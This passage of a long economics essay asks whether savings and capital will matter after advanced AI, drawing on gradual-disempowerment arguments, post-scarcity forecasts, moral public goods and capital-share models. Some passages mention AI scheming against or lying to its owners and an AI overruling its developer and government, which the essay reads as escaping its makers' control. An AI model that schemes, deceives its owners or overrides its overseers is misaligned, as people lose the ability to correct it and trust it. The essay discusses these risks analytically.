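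The reader's main candidates were the things that limit the wider use of AI. The first was computing power, and the reader pointed to Nvidia, which sells AI chips and was already among the world's most valuable companies. Making more computing power requires chip factories, electricity and rare earth minerals. Millidge similarly expected AI systems to be slowed by limited computing power, limited energy and the time it takes to build things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) names land, energy and raw materials as things AI systems might outbid people for.

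One reply was that chip factories and power stations are themselves capital. This is true, so the argument doesn't refute Laine's claim that capital as a whole will matter more. But the argument does matter to anyone with a particular portfolio. The reader compared an ice cream truck with a rare earth refinery. Both are capital, but only the refinery would give its owner much power.

The argument also implies conflict among the rich. Walmart and Apple sell mostly to ordinary people, and Google and Facebook sell advertising aimed at them. If ordinary people lost their incomes, these companies would lose business too, while a company selling chips to other AI companies might do well. The reader therefore expected some very powerful businesses to have a strong interest in keeping people prosperous.

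Predicting how long any one thing will stay scarce is much harder. A shortage of chips gives people a reason to build chip factories, and very capable AI may help them do so. The shortage could then move to electricity and later to something else, enriching different people each time. Land complicates Millidge's argument because people can't easily make more of it. If land turned out to be the last thing in short supply, landowners might do well, including the heirs of the old aristocracy.

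### Keeping the shares and losing the decisions

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people as a whole could lose control without any AI system seizing it. They start from the idea that economies and governments serve people fairly well because these systems need people. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. About 60% of American output goes to pay workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful.

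A company might begin by letting AI choose its suppliers, then its staff and its investments, because AI decides faster and better. Competitors that wait for human approval lose business, and investors move their money to companies with fewer delays. People may still own every share, but the decisions are too fast, numerous and complicated for them to follow. This can happen without anyone planning it, and it can begin even before AI is ready, because people who expect AI to replace a skill have less reason to learn it.

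Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People stay rich through dividends or government payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Output grows quickly, so everything seems to be going well, but more and more of that output serves AI operations unrelated to human needs. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities such as food, though entertainment might be almost free. AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers stop making things that only people need.

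Governments might not stop this, because they would need people less too. Kulveit and colleagues compare the situation to oil states, which can listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police, would be in a similar position. If it supported everyone with regular payments, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their profits to lobby for rules that made them even richer.

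The account is persuasive about why people would hand over decisions, but less so about why owners would never get them back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because if households lost their wages, many companies would lose their customers, and a slump or an angry electorate could slow AI investment while people still had a good deal of control.

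### Whether owners could take the decisions back

One critic of Kulveit and colleagues thought a few people might well gain enormous power, but doubted that everyone would lose it. The critic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since companies today mostly serve their shareholders' interests even though shareholders rarely understand the companies they own. Shareholders who wanted to fund art or "fill the world with happy lizards" could probably still do so after AGI. The critic also argued that if people were starving while machines built monuments to themselves, a politician who promised to stop it should win easily.

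This reply relies on three conditions. AI systems must be honest enough that owners can find out what their companies are doing. People must not give AI systems strong property rights until they are confident that those systems share human values. And governments must not end up in a world war so desperate that they would accept any risk to win. If all three conditions hold, an owner can ask what her AI is doing, get a true answer and order it to do something else. The critic was not certain of the first condition. He or she put the chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%, and the chance that it would lie seriously without scheming at perhaps another 10%.

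A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed with much of this but thought people could lose control even if all three conditions roughly held. Companies can do great harm without lying, and AI systems might make most of the decisions without ever legally owning anything. The co-author also admitted knowing very little about what the companies in their own share portfolio were doing. Even a chief executive who sees that the company is doing harm may feel unable to stop if every competitor does the same, because the company would lose business and the harm would continue.

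How much this matters depends on how much growth a company loses by keeping people in charge. Suppose competitors grow 20% a year, and one owner's company grows 18% because she insists that people approve its decisions. After 20 years it is still 71% as large as it would have been, which many owners would accept. If it grows only 10% a year, it ends up 18% as large, and few investors will wait that long. An honest AI adviser could reduce the loss by explaining in a minute what would take a human team a month. But if people have to understand thousands of decisions a day to approve them well, even a perfectly honest adviser won't help much.

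Owners also have to want to intervene. Someone whose shares double every year may ask few questions, and the people most harmed by a company may own none of it. The critic's reply works better for a large, attentive owner with a good AI adviser than for a saver with a pension.

### Losing influence and not knowing who will have it

Millidge and Kulveit et al. both predict that influence will pass from human owners to AI systems. The evidence about families and the argument about scarcity support only the weaker claim that nobody can now tell who will have influence. Someone with money should respond differently to each claim.

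If human owners are going to lose their influence, a person who wants to change the world with her money should use it while it can still do so. She might spend it on preventing that loss. Millidge, for example, wanted rules against creating AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control. Someone who only wants a comfortable life has less reason to hurry, since Millidge expected well-invested savings to grow even as their share of the economy shrank.

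Uncertainty alone is a much weaker reason to spend. Suppose ten donors each hold a tenth of all influence, and one of them, chosen at random, will end up with all of it. A donor with scope-sensitive goals should value a one in ten chance of everything about as much as keeping her tenth for certain, so the gamble gives her no reason to stop saving. Someone who wants a secure old age should want to avoid this gamble and spread his money as widely as he can.

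The odds may be worse than one in ten. The winner might be a founder nobody has heard of, a government official or an AI system, in which case all ten donors should expect to lose on average. In England, wealth seems to have improved a family's chances for several generations, but education and connections mattered a great deal at the time.

Uncertainty is also a reason to distrust confident advice about which asset will do best. Someone who puts everything into chip companies is betting that chips will stay scarce and that their owners will keep the gains. An investor who kept some money in liquid assets could respond to the next shortage, but the price of whatever was scarce would probably have risen by the time everyone could see the shortage.

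## The case that aligned superintelligence makes human money and effort unnecessary

An investor could pick the right assets, keep every share through the transition, and still have almost no use for her money, because a superintelligence has already supplied whatever she meant to buy. People often say, in this spirit, that an aligned superintelligence will take care of everything. They may mean any of three predictions, which differ in whom they assume the AI serves.

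The mildest prediction is that machines will produce so much that everyone has good food, medicine and housing, and extra money adds little to their comfort. This requires little of the AI's aims. It could obey a few company owners, as long as they, or a government that taxes them, pass a small part of the output on to everybody else.

A stronger prediction is that the AI will already be doing whatever good a donor would have paid for, leaving charities with nothing to fund. A retired doctor's volunteer work at a clinic would also be medically unnecessary, though patients may still enjoy her company. This prediction assumes that the goals of the AI, or of the people who control it, roughly match the donor's. An AI aligned only with its owner's goals would cure malaria if the owner cared about doing so, but might not otherwise.

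The most radical prediction is that the AI acts on its own moral judgement and ignores who owned what. It would give billionaires and poor people alike whatever it thought was right. To do this, it would have to be free to overrule its developer, its owner and the government.

Someone can accept the prediction about comfort but reject the other two. Laine, for example, thought there was a decent chance of material plenty for most people, but he didn't expect equal resources or opportunities, and he worried about a static society.

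### How much growth comfort for everyone needs

Laine supported the prediction about comfort with a calculation that assumed only the United States captured the wealth from AI and its government gave nothing to the rest of the world. If American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times and they gave 1% of it to foreigners, the donation would be equivalent to $500,000 for every person on Earth.

Laine's arithmetic holds up. Sixteen doublings multiply a fortune by 65,536, which Laine rounded to 70,000. Giving $500,000 to each of 8 billion people costs $4,000 trillion. If that is 1% of what the billionaires own, they own $400,000 trillion and had about $6.1 trillion before the doublings, which is roughly what American billionaires owned when Laine wrote. The starting figure matters little, since one extra doubling makes up for a starting fortune half as large.

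The growth is the hardest requirement to meet. If the world's wealth today is $500 trillion, the billionaires alone would need 800 times that amount.

| Growth of the billionaires' real wealth | Time for one doubling | Time for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 375 years |
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 116 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 42 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 16 years |
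| Doubling every three months | 3 months | 4 years |

Laine had in mind an intelligence explosion in which the economy doubles within months. At the growth rates of the last century, no one now alive would live to see the result Laine calculated. More generous billionaires would make little difference. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander tells anxious readers that their worst case is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. If every American billionaire gave 10%, about 13 doublings would be enough, but at 3% growth a year they would still take about 300 years.

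Laine also measured wealth by how much of what humans need it can buy. A billionaire's shares could rise 65,536-fold because data centres multiply, but that would help nobody else unless food, medicine and houses also became easier to produce. He warned that events on the way to such wealth might take power from so many people that even their comfort would be in doubt.

If the growth does come, though, giving becomes very cheap. An owner whose wealth doubles every year earns back a gift of 1% in about five days. So the prediction about comfort could come true even without a universal basic income, if owners care slightly about strangers. It would fail if they didn't care at all and no government made them pay.

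### Musk's prediction that money will lose its relevance

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, goes further and expects money itself to become irrelevant. In late 2025 he told a podcast that it "disappears as a concept" once AI and robots can satisfy all human needs (Royle, 2025, *Bad luck, six-figure earners*). By July 2026 he had told The Economist that money would not matter by 2036 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He was less definite in September, when he said it was "not clear" to him that money would even matter, and that anyone who wanted a castle would have robots to build it (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*).

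Musk argues that people want money only for goods and services, so they will stop needing it when robots produce more than anyone can consume. He expects output to grow faster than the supply of money, which would make prices fall. But falling prices make each dollar more useful to anyone who has money. If all prices fell by 99%, $10,000 in savings would buy what $1 million buys now. Money stops mattering only for things whose price falls to zero, and prices don't all fall together. Robots might build a castle for $50, but the land under it could still cost $50 million.

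He has also called money "a database for labor allocation", meaning that people use wages to decide where to work. Full automation would end that use of money, but not its use in deciding who gets land, energy or the robots' time. Royle asks who would then get the larger home in the better location.

Musk has a financial interest in this forecast, since his Tesla pay package includes a target of a million humanoid robots. He has also repeatedly pushed back his dates. His own fortune shows why abundance wouldn't make large holdings pointless. When the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him about becoming the first trillionaire, he answered that the figure only represented his percentage of companies he had built, as Rogelberg reported in *Despite his new trillionaire status* (2026). But that percentage also brings votes and control, which he would keep even if material goods were free for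 everyone.

Other rich men in the industry disagree with Musk. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that money would still matter in ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that the investor Vinod Khosla would add the condition "only if the politics permits this great abundance" to Musk's prediction. Khosla's version better describes what comfort for everyone would require, because even if robots could produce enough food for the world, people would still have to decide who gets it.

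### What robots cannot make more of

Laine argued that abundance stays finite however fast the economy grows, so something has to determine who gets what. Prices do that unless one AI plans the whole economy. One reader thought a single planner was the likely outcome, expecting the first superintelligence to take control of everything before a rival appeared. If two arrived together, they would bargain, merge their aims and act as one. Such a system could also find out what people wanted without watching what they bought. Another reader expected several AI systems with uneven abilities to coexist, perhaps briefly, but long enough to shape what came next. Laine thought a single planner was plausible but not the most likely outcome.

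Even a single planner that served everyone's wishes would sometimes face two families who wanted the same lake house. It could give everyone an equal number of tokens and let the families bid, which would show who wanted the house more. The tokens would work as money, but nobody could buy them with old savings, so the survival of prices would not by itself help someone who had saved.

Abundance soon runs into limits, such as the supply of land. The Earth has about 15 billion hectares, including deserts and Antarctica, which is less than two hectares per person. If each of 8 billion people asked for a castle on ten hectares, the robots would need more than five times the Earth's land. They could build upwards, under the sea or on other planets, but most people would not get a castle where they wanted one.

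On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects that if humanity spreads through space, anything later populations can't make more of will soar in value, such as land on Earth and authentic art and artefacts. An AI might copy a Vermeer so exactly that no expert could tell the difference, and someone who just likes looking at the painting would lose nothing by owning the copy. A collector who wants the canvas Vermeer touched would still have to outbid other collectors.

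Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded a hedge fund, disputes part of this. *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (Landymore, 2026) describes a letter that Aschenbrenner wrote to investors in November. He thinks asteroid mining could make gold plentiful in the early 2030s. He also expects property to lose the value it gets from being near other buildings and people, because robots will be able to build anything anywhere. His fund lost 65% in one quarter that year, which is some reason to doubt his dates. He is probably right about gold if mining in space becomes cheap, since gold from an asteroid is as good as any other. He is half right about property. Robots could build a street of Parisian houses in a desert, but they couldn't move the Seine there or make Parisians live there.

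Rank is scarce by definition, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Alexander suggests that people could move into virtual worlds and each be the richest person in their own. This would satisfy someone who wants to feel on top, but not someone who wants other real people to admire her. Money may not buy that admiration either. Laine guessed that once work was gone, people would compete for status through their social connections, and he would sooner advise a bystander to build those than to save money.

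In a world of plenty, most people would still have some uses for money, but modest ones, such as buying a house by a particular lake. Alexander writes that inequality doesn't sound especially harmful if it only means that some people own more prestige goods than others. That seems right, at least while everyone is comfortable and nobody can turn prestige goods into power.

### Eight hundred stars

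People with scope-sensitive goals can always use more resources, however much they have. Suppose a woman has $1 million, or two billionths of the world's $500 trillion in wealth. If she keeps that share and people one day divide the Milky Way's roughly 400 billion stars in proportion to wealth, she will get about 800 stars.

This assumes she gets far more than she can count on. The essay *on owning galaxies* attributes the idea that AI shares will be tradable for galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination", and whether any property claim would survive a superintelligence is a separate, large question. But even if she did get the stars, it isn't obvious how they would benefit her.

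One star is far more than she needs for her own comfort. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Most stars are much dimmer, but even one with a thousandth of the Sun's output would give her 20 billion times the power humanity uses now. The other 799 wouldn't make her noticeably more comfortable. One of Laine's readers argued on similar grounds that the difference between a nice house and a cheap flat today matters more than the difference between a whole planet and half of one.

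Another reader objected that a larger store of usable energy could keep a person alive for longer. If so, someone who considers a life twice as long almost twice as good should want the whole planet. The first reader agreed, provided that lifespan depended on money and the government didn't guarantee it as a right. So a selfish goal can be scope-sensitive too. Status is a weaker reason to want the extra stars. An equal division would give each of 8 billion people 50 stars, so 800 would put her well above average, but a fortune of $1.1 trillion, roughly Musk's in June 2026, would bring 880 million stars at the same rate.

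An altruist could do far more with 800 stars. Suppose, for illustration, that each star could support 10 billion good lives at a time. Her stars would then support 8 trillion people, a thousand times Earth's population today. If she thinks each of those lives matters as much as a life today, she would conclude that this does more good than any charity in history.

But her ownership matters only as far as she would use the stars differently from whoever would otherwise have them. She adds nothing if an AI aligned with humanity's welfare would have filled them with good lives anyway, and all 8 trillion people if the next owner would have left them empty. Whether a superintelligence makes a donor unnecessary therefore depends on how closely its use of resources would match that donor's aims. It can't make every donor unnecessary, because donors want different things. An AI that filled the galaxy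 with happy people would give a donor who wanted it left untouched more reason to want stars of her own.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

The altruist might end up with more than 800 stars by trading. One of Laine's readers estimated that less than 3% of income today goes to broadly altruistic purposes. If most owners cared mainly about Earth and the people near them, she could trade her claims on Earth for distant stars they hardly wanted. The reader guessed that she might gain more than ten times the influence her share of wealth suggests. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also predicts that people whose wants are easily satisfied would trade most of their resources to people with scope-sensitive goals.

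The essay is mainly about a different kind of bargain, which could affect how nearly everyone's wealth gets used. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty, but that none of them wants enough to pay for alone.

Christiano, who gave the idea its name, imagined a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. A coin does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about that peasant than about himself, so giving the coin away is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. If a tax takes one coin from every noble, however, the peasants gain a thousand coins, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as the coin he loses, so every noble prefers the tax even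 though none would give on his own.

Forethought applies the same reasoning to a society in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with a shared good that everyone values a little, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations hardly at all. Without coordination, they all choose simulations. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so everyone would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

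As a second example, suppose the world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people, and each person's satisfaction is √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*. She spends *x* on basic comforts and *y* on simulations of herself, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic comforts | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
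| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone spends $400 on comforts, at which point another dollar of them is worth only 0.025 to her, the same as a dollar of simulations. She spends the rest on simulations. If all 10 billion people agree to match one another, each dollar she gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. With fewer than five billion people in the agreement, the shared good would get nothing.

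In this model, rather selfish people spend 99% of the world's wealth on something they all believe in, because they can make binding agreements with one another and no one person owns everything. As long as each of them cares at least a little, their generosity matters much less than what they happen to agree on.

Shared goods are hard to fund because everyone would like the others to contribute. If 999,999 galaxy owners switch to the shared good, the last one does about 0.1% better by keeping his simulations, and every owner can reason the same way. Forethought at first expected superintelligence to solve this with clever contracts, but grew sceptical. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails when a single person refuses, even for a silly reason. If 90% is enough, each person's signature will almost never make the difference, so she has little reason to sign. People might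 even use advanced technology to stop themselves caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. For now, the essay favours widely shared power and governments that can tax.

This is a serious problem for the idea that superintelligence will do donors' work for them. An AI aligned with one owner's aims would help her withhold her contribution as skilfully as it helped her with anything else. Even if everyone had a perfectly loyal superintelligence, something they all wanted could still go unfunded.

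The essay also describes a way to fund shared goods without a government, which its proponents call evidential cooperation in large worlds. A large enough universe may contain vast numbers of minds that reason much as we do. A person's choice about whether to fund a shared good is then evidence that they will choose the same way, so if she refuses, she should expect them to refuse too. Even a dictator would have this reason to be generous. But the argument works only on people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that enough distant minds think like theirs, so it seems unwise to rely on it much.

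Forethought says its results depend on people's preferences. If people give a fixed share of their resources to good causes whatever those causes cost, as many seem to do now, coordination changes nothing. If people's private wants weaken as they are satisfied, one ruler may fund more shared goods than many people who can't coordinate, because one person's wants run out sooner. People may also coordinate in smaller groups. For example, someone who values his country's benefit a hundred times as much as a universal good would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people from all countries. And a large majority might agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

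The evidence from foreign aid is mixed. A critic of Christiano's argument noted that the share of national income rich countries give has fallen since 1960, despite their target of 0.7%. The critic thought governments would coordinate on poverty relief, as they do on pollution or disease, if people really regarded it as a shared project. Christiano replied that international coordination is generally weak and that countries keep their climate promises no better.

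### An AI that ignores who owned what

A superintelligence that acted on its own moral judgement could provide what everyone wanted without waiting for anyone to pay. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines such systems ruling "like benevolent gods". They might level out inequalities at once, or let the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two so that they didn't feel robbed.

Alexander doubts that anyone would build an AI that serves the public good and is allowed to overrule everyone. An AI company always has an interest in telling its AI to obey the company, and a government likewise wants the AI to obey the government. Even a selfless developer might hesitate, because nobody can be sure how well an AI is aligned with the public good, and one that is allowed to overrule everyone is hard to switch off after it makes a terrible mistake. Alexander thinks that most scenarios in which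 this works need an objective morality so compelling that any sufficiently intelligent being would follow it, even if people had programmed it to want something else. Such a morality may exist, but counting on it means expecting the AI to escape its makers' control and still turn out well.

Weaker forms of moral judgement are much easier to imagine. A developer can train an AI to refuse to help with a murder and still expect it to do almost anything else its customers ask. But an AI like that doesn't change who owns what, and people with money go on directing it. Musk seems to expect something like this. Fore reports that he advises young people to study as broadly as they can, so that they will know what to ask the robots for. In that future, people no longer have to do the work but still have to decide what is worth doing, and those who own the most robots have the most say.

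## Whether income moves from workers to owners of capital

Whether the people with the most robots will have the most say depends heavily on how much income the robots bring them. Most income now goes to workers. In rich countries, the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners of capital, has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, according to Trammell and Patel. The rest, the labour share, has gone to workers. If human work lost nearly all its market value, as Laine assumed, the capital share would rise close to 100%.

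Adding machines does not automatically move income from workers to owners of capital. A delivery company with ten drivers and ten vans gains almost nothing from an eleventh van, because nobody is free to drive it. If vans became plentiful, they would be cheap to rent, and companies would have to pay more to attract drivers. But if vans drove themselves, the eleventh would be as useful as the tenth, and drivers would have little bargaining power.

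### The formula behind the argument

The elasticity of substitution puts a number on this difference. At an elasticity of 2, firms use about 2% more machines per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines. At 0.5, they use only about half a percent more. Economists often describe an economy with a formula that keeps this number fixed, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

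Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight capital has in production. ρ sets how easily capital can replace labour, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − ρ).

To find the capital share, suppose that competition makes each machine earn whatever one more machine would add to output. That amount is the derivative of Y with respect to K, which is aK^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying by K gives the income of all the machines together, and dividing by Y gives their share:

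capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

If the elasticity is above 1, ρ is positive, so aK^ρ grows as people add capital and the capital share rises. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and the capital share falls. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the capital share stays at a.

Suppose a is 0.35 and K and L are both 1. Output is then 1, and owners get 0.35 of it and workers 0.65. The table shows what happens if capital grows tenfold and labour stays the same.

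| Elasticity | Output | Capital share | Owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 5% | 0.07 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 35% | 0.78 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 63% | 1.94 | 1.14 |

If the number of machines grows tenfold, their owners earn about a fifth of what they earned before when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, and more than five times as much when it is 2. With an elasticity of 2, the owners' share of total income would reach 84% if capital grew a hundredfold and 94% if it grew a thousandfold.

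Workers' income rises in every row, so pay can rise even as labour's share falls. But this example only adds machines, and new technology can also raise a by letting machines do tasks that used to need people. If a rose from 0.35 to 0.9 while capital grew tenfold, with an elasticity of 2, output would reach 8.7 but workers' income would fall to 0.29, less than half its starting level.

### Complements so far

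Trammell and Patel argue that labour and capital have been complements until now, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and that full automation will make them substitutes. Their essay is partly a reply to the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in 2013 that the elasticity was already above 1, so the rich could take an ever larger share of income just by saving. Trammell and Patel disagree with him about the past but think his claim will probably hold in the future.

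Most of the evidence from the past suggests that capital does not easily replace labour. A 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found this to be true at least for the United States. Studies of individual firms and industries have found the same. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker also tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital, as theory predicts when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1.

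Trammell and Patel also point to what inventors work on. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten extra robots, while making the workers 1% better would be worth one extra worker. Inventors would therefore concentrate on the robots. In reality most inventions save labour, which suggests that firms are short of labour.

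The long stability of the capital share is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of exactly 1 would also produce it. An elasticity of 0.5 fits only if technology raises workers' productivity as fast as capital grows. For example, if the number of machines grows tenfold while inventions make each worker ten times as productive, capital and effective labor grow in proportion, and the capital share stays at 35%.

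Piketty's evidence was that in Britain and France, capital fell relative to output in the mid-twentieth century, and capital's share of income fell too. If capital and labour were complements, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who argued that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions if one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices.

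None of these studies could measure the effect of machines that need no people, because no such machines existed. In Patel's June 2026 interview, Trammell said that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. A factory may run without workers, but people helped to build its machines and extract its raw materials. Across the whole supply chain, capital receives only about half of the value of American computers and electronics, and that share has been very stable.

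The forecast therefore depends on whether AI and robots can do the last tasks that still need people. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines can make every product or a close substitute for it. Even then, some people could still work, possibly for very high wages, but the economy would no longer be short of workers. Full automation seems likely eventually if AI and robotics keep improving. Its timing is much harder to predict, because one essential task that only people can do would be enough to keep labour valuable.

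### Growth from capital alone

Once machines can do everything, including building more machines, output could simply be proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Here A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at a rate of sA − δ. Suppose $100 of machines produces $30 a year and loses $10 to wear. If people reinvest half of the output, the stock of machines grows by $15 minus $10, or 5% a year. If they reinvest 70%, it grows by 11%. If better technology doubles what the machines produce and people still reinvest half, growth rises to 20% a year and stays there.

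Capital alone doesn't drive growth today. Extra saving buys more machines, but there are soon too few people to use them, so it raises output for a while without permanently speeding up growth. Trammell and Patel count this as further evidence that labour is still scarce. If capital alone already drove growth, each big invention should have permanently raised the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. Trammell adds that growth might not keep accelerating even after full automation, though he thinks a permanent limit on acceleration is unlikely.

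Interest rates could stay high in such an economy because an extra machine would earn as much as the ones before it. In the example, an owner makes $30 on $100 of machines and loses $10 to wear, so the return is 20% a year however many machines there are. The production function gives a similar result with an elasticity of 2. The yearly earnings of a unit of capital fall from 0.35 to 0.19 when capital grows tenfold, but they never fall below 0.1225, which is a^(1/ρ).

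A high return on machines doesn't guarantee a high return on everything people want. In Patel's interview, Trammell imagined one robot turning into 100 robots within a year. That is an enormous rate of interest when measured in robots. But if the price of a robot fell by 99% relative to a ballet ticket, the 100 robots would buy only as many tickets as the one robot did a year earlier. Saving would therefore help someone who wants a fleet of spaceships, but not someone who mainly wants to watch dancers.

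### Whether returns can stay high forever

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income a good deal but doubts that the share will reach 100%. He points out that investors add machines only while a new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward them for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year. Capital can grow without limit only if returns stay above this threshold however much capital there is. If returns ever fall below it, investors stop adding machines, and workers keep whatever share of income they have at that point.

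In the worked example, with an elasticity of 2, if investors need each machine to earn 20% of its cost a year, they stop adding capital once it has grown about ninefold, and the capital share settles at 61%. If they need 15%, capital grows 68-fold and the share settles at 82%. The share approaches 100% only if they will accept 12.25% or less. So workers could still receive a fair amount of income in an economy with very good robots.

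Albrecht thinks AI may raise the hurdle, because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. A chip may still work after three years, but few people will pay much to use it if newer ones are far better. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and investors want another 3% for waiting, a chip has to earn 33% of its price annually. In the worked example, that hurdle would leave the capital share at 37%, hardly above where it started.

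Obsolescence is unlikely to stop capital from growing as long as the work that chips do keeps its value, because the progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes computing cheaper. Suppose a chip costs $100 and earns $20 a year, which is less than investors require. If the price of an equally good chip falls 30% a year and the chip still earns $20 a year, an investor can buy one two years later for $49 and earn 41% a year.

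The value of a given amount of computing fell quickly for decades. In Patel's interview, Trammell described Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, as that value halving every 18 months. Patel cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that computing took a shrinking share of spending even as the number of transistors grew enormously. But Patel also said that the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent in June 2026 than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. One chip's price during an investment boom is weak evidence about the distant future, but it fits the idea that more capable AI creates new uses for computing faster than the industry can supply it.

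Albrecht is right that easy substitution does not by itself push the labour share to zero, but Laine's argument doesn't depend on the share falling that low. If the capital share settled at 80%, the remaining 20% would matter greatly to people who live on wages, but owners would still receive four times as much income as all workers combined.

Returns could also fall because something other than labour runs short. Robots need metals and energy, and solar panels need land. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and they see few signs of that share rising. They expect the share to approach 100% once people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but think this may be a long way off.

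A shortage of land would not necessarily help workers. Land is also capital, so higher rents would mostly move money from robot owners to landowners. Workers might lose if AI businesses outbid them for land.

### Work that people want a human to do

The economist Alex Imas gives a better reason to think workers might keep a large share of income. In Patel's interview, he described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human is involved. He meant this to include more than dancers and musicians. A doctor might let machines handle the insurance forms and even the diagnosis, and patients might still pay extra to hear the results from a person.

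If people spend 30% of their income on the human part of services and machines do everything else, workers receive 30% of all income, however many robots there are. But if owners invest half of all income in machines that other machines build, and people spend 30% of the rest on the human part of services, workers receive only 15%.

Workers could keep a share of income even if everything except human company were automated. Suppose robots made 100 times as many clothes and the price of clothes fell by 99.5%. People would then spend half as much on clothes and could spend the difference on human company. The labour share could rise because machines had become so productive, provided people got tired of machine-made things quickly enough.

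To test whether people value human involvement, Imas and his colleagues asked participants to bid real money for an art print. Participants valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When the researchers said there would be 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, but the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a related experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, in which people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good after learning that some others could not buy it. In follow-up work with Graelin Mandel, Imas found that AI involvement in making a product greatly reduced this premium.

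These experiments show that people will pay for a human maker, but not that they would spend a large part of their income this way. The effect of the 500 copies suggests that buyers cared more about a connection with one artist than about human work as such. That is much more encouraging for therapists and teachers than for people who pack boxes. Imas acknowledged that economists don't have the data to make a forecast. He wants studies of how much people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service.

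Imas and Trammell also drew different lessons from history. Imas recalled that in the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo came to fear that machines would leave workers unemployed. Machines took over the jobs Ricardo knew, but people spent the savings on services, and the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is now close to its record. Trammell imagined a Mongolian centuries ago making the opposite mistake, expecting that people in the future would have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending.

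Trammell's comparison seems closer to the question. Most new service jobs after Ricardo's time went to people because no machine could do them. Few customers cared, for example, whether a human or a machine processed their cheque. Singing is one of the few services for which customers have always wanted a person, and spending on it didn't grow to fill the economy. Trammell expects the same to happen again, but accepts that it might not.

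He also argued that average tastes may matter less than the tastes of the people who save most. As in Christiano's model, people who keep reinvesting could come to own most of the wealth. If they had scope-sensitive goals that machines could serve, nearly all spending would go to machines, even if everyone else loved human company. Imas replied that rich industrialists have usually also wanted admiration, which led them to build libraries.

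### Higher wages and a vanishing share

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo of Yale University (2025) models an economy in which workers as a group earn more than before AGI but end up with almost none of total income. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He counts the energy and machinery AI needs for physical work as part of computing power.

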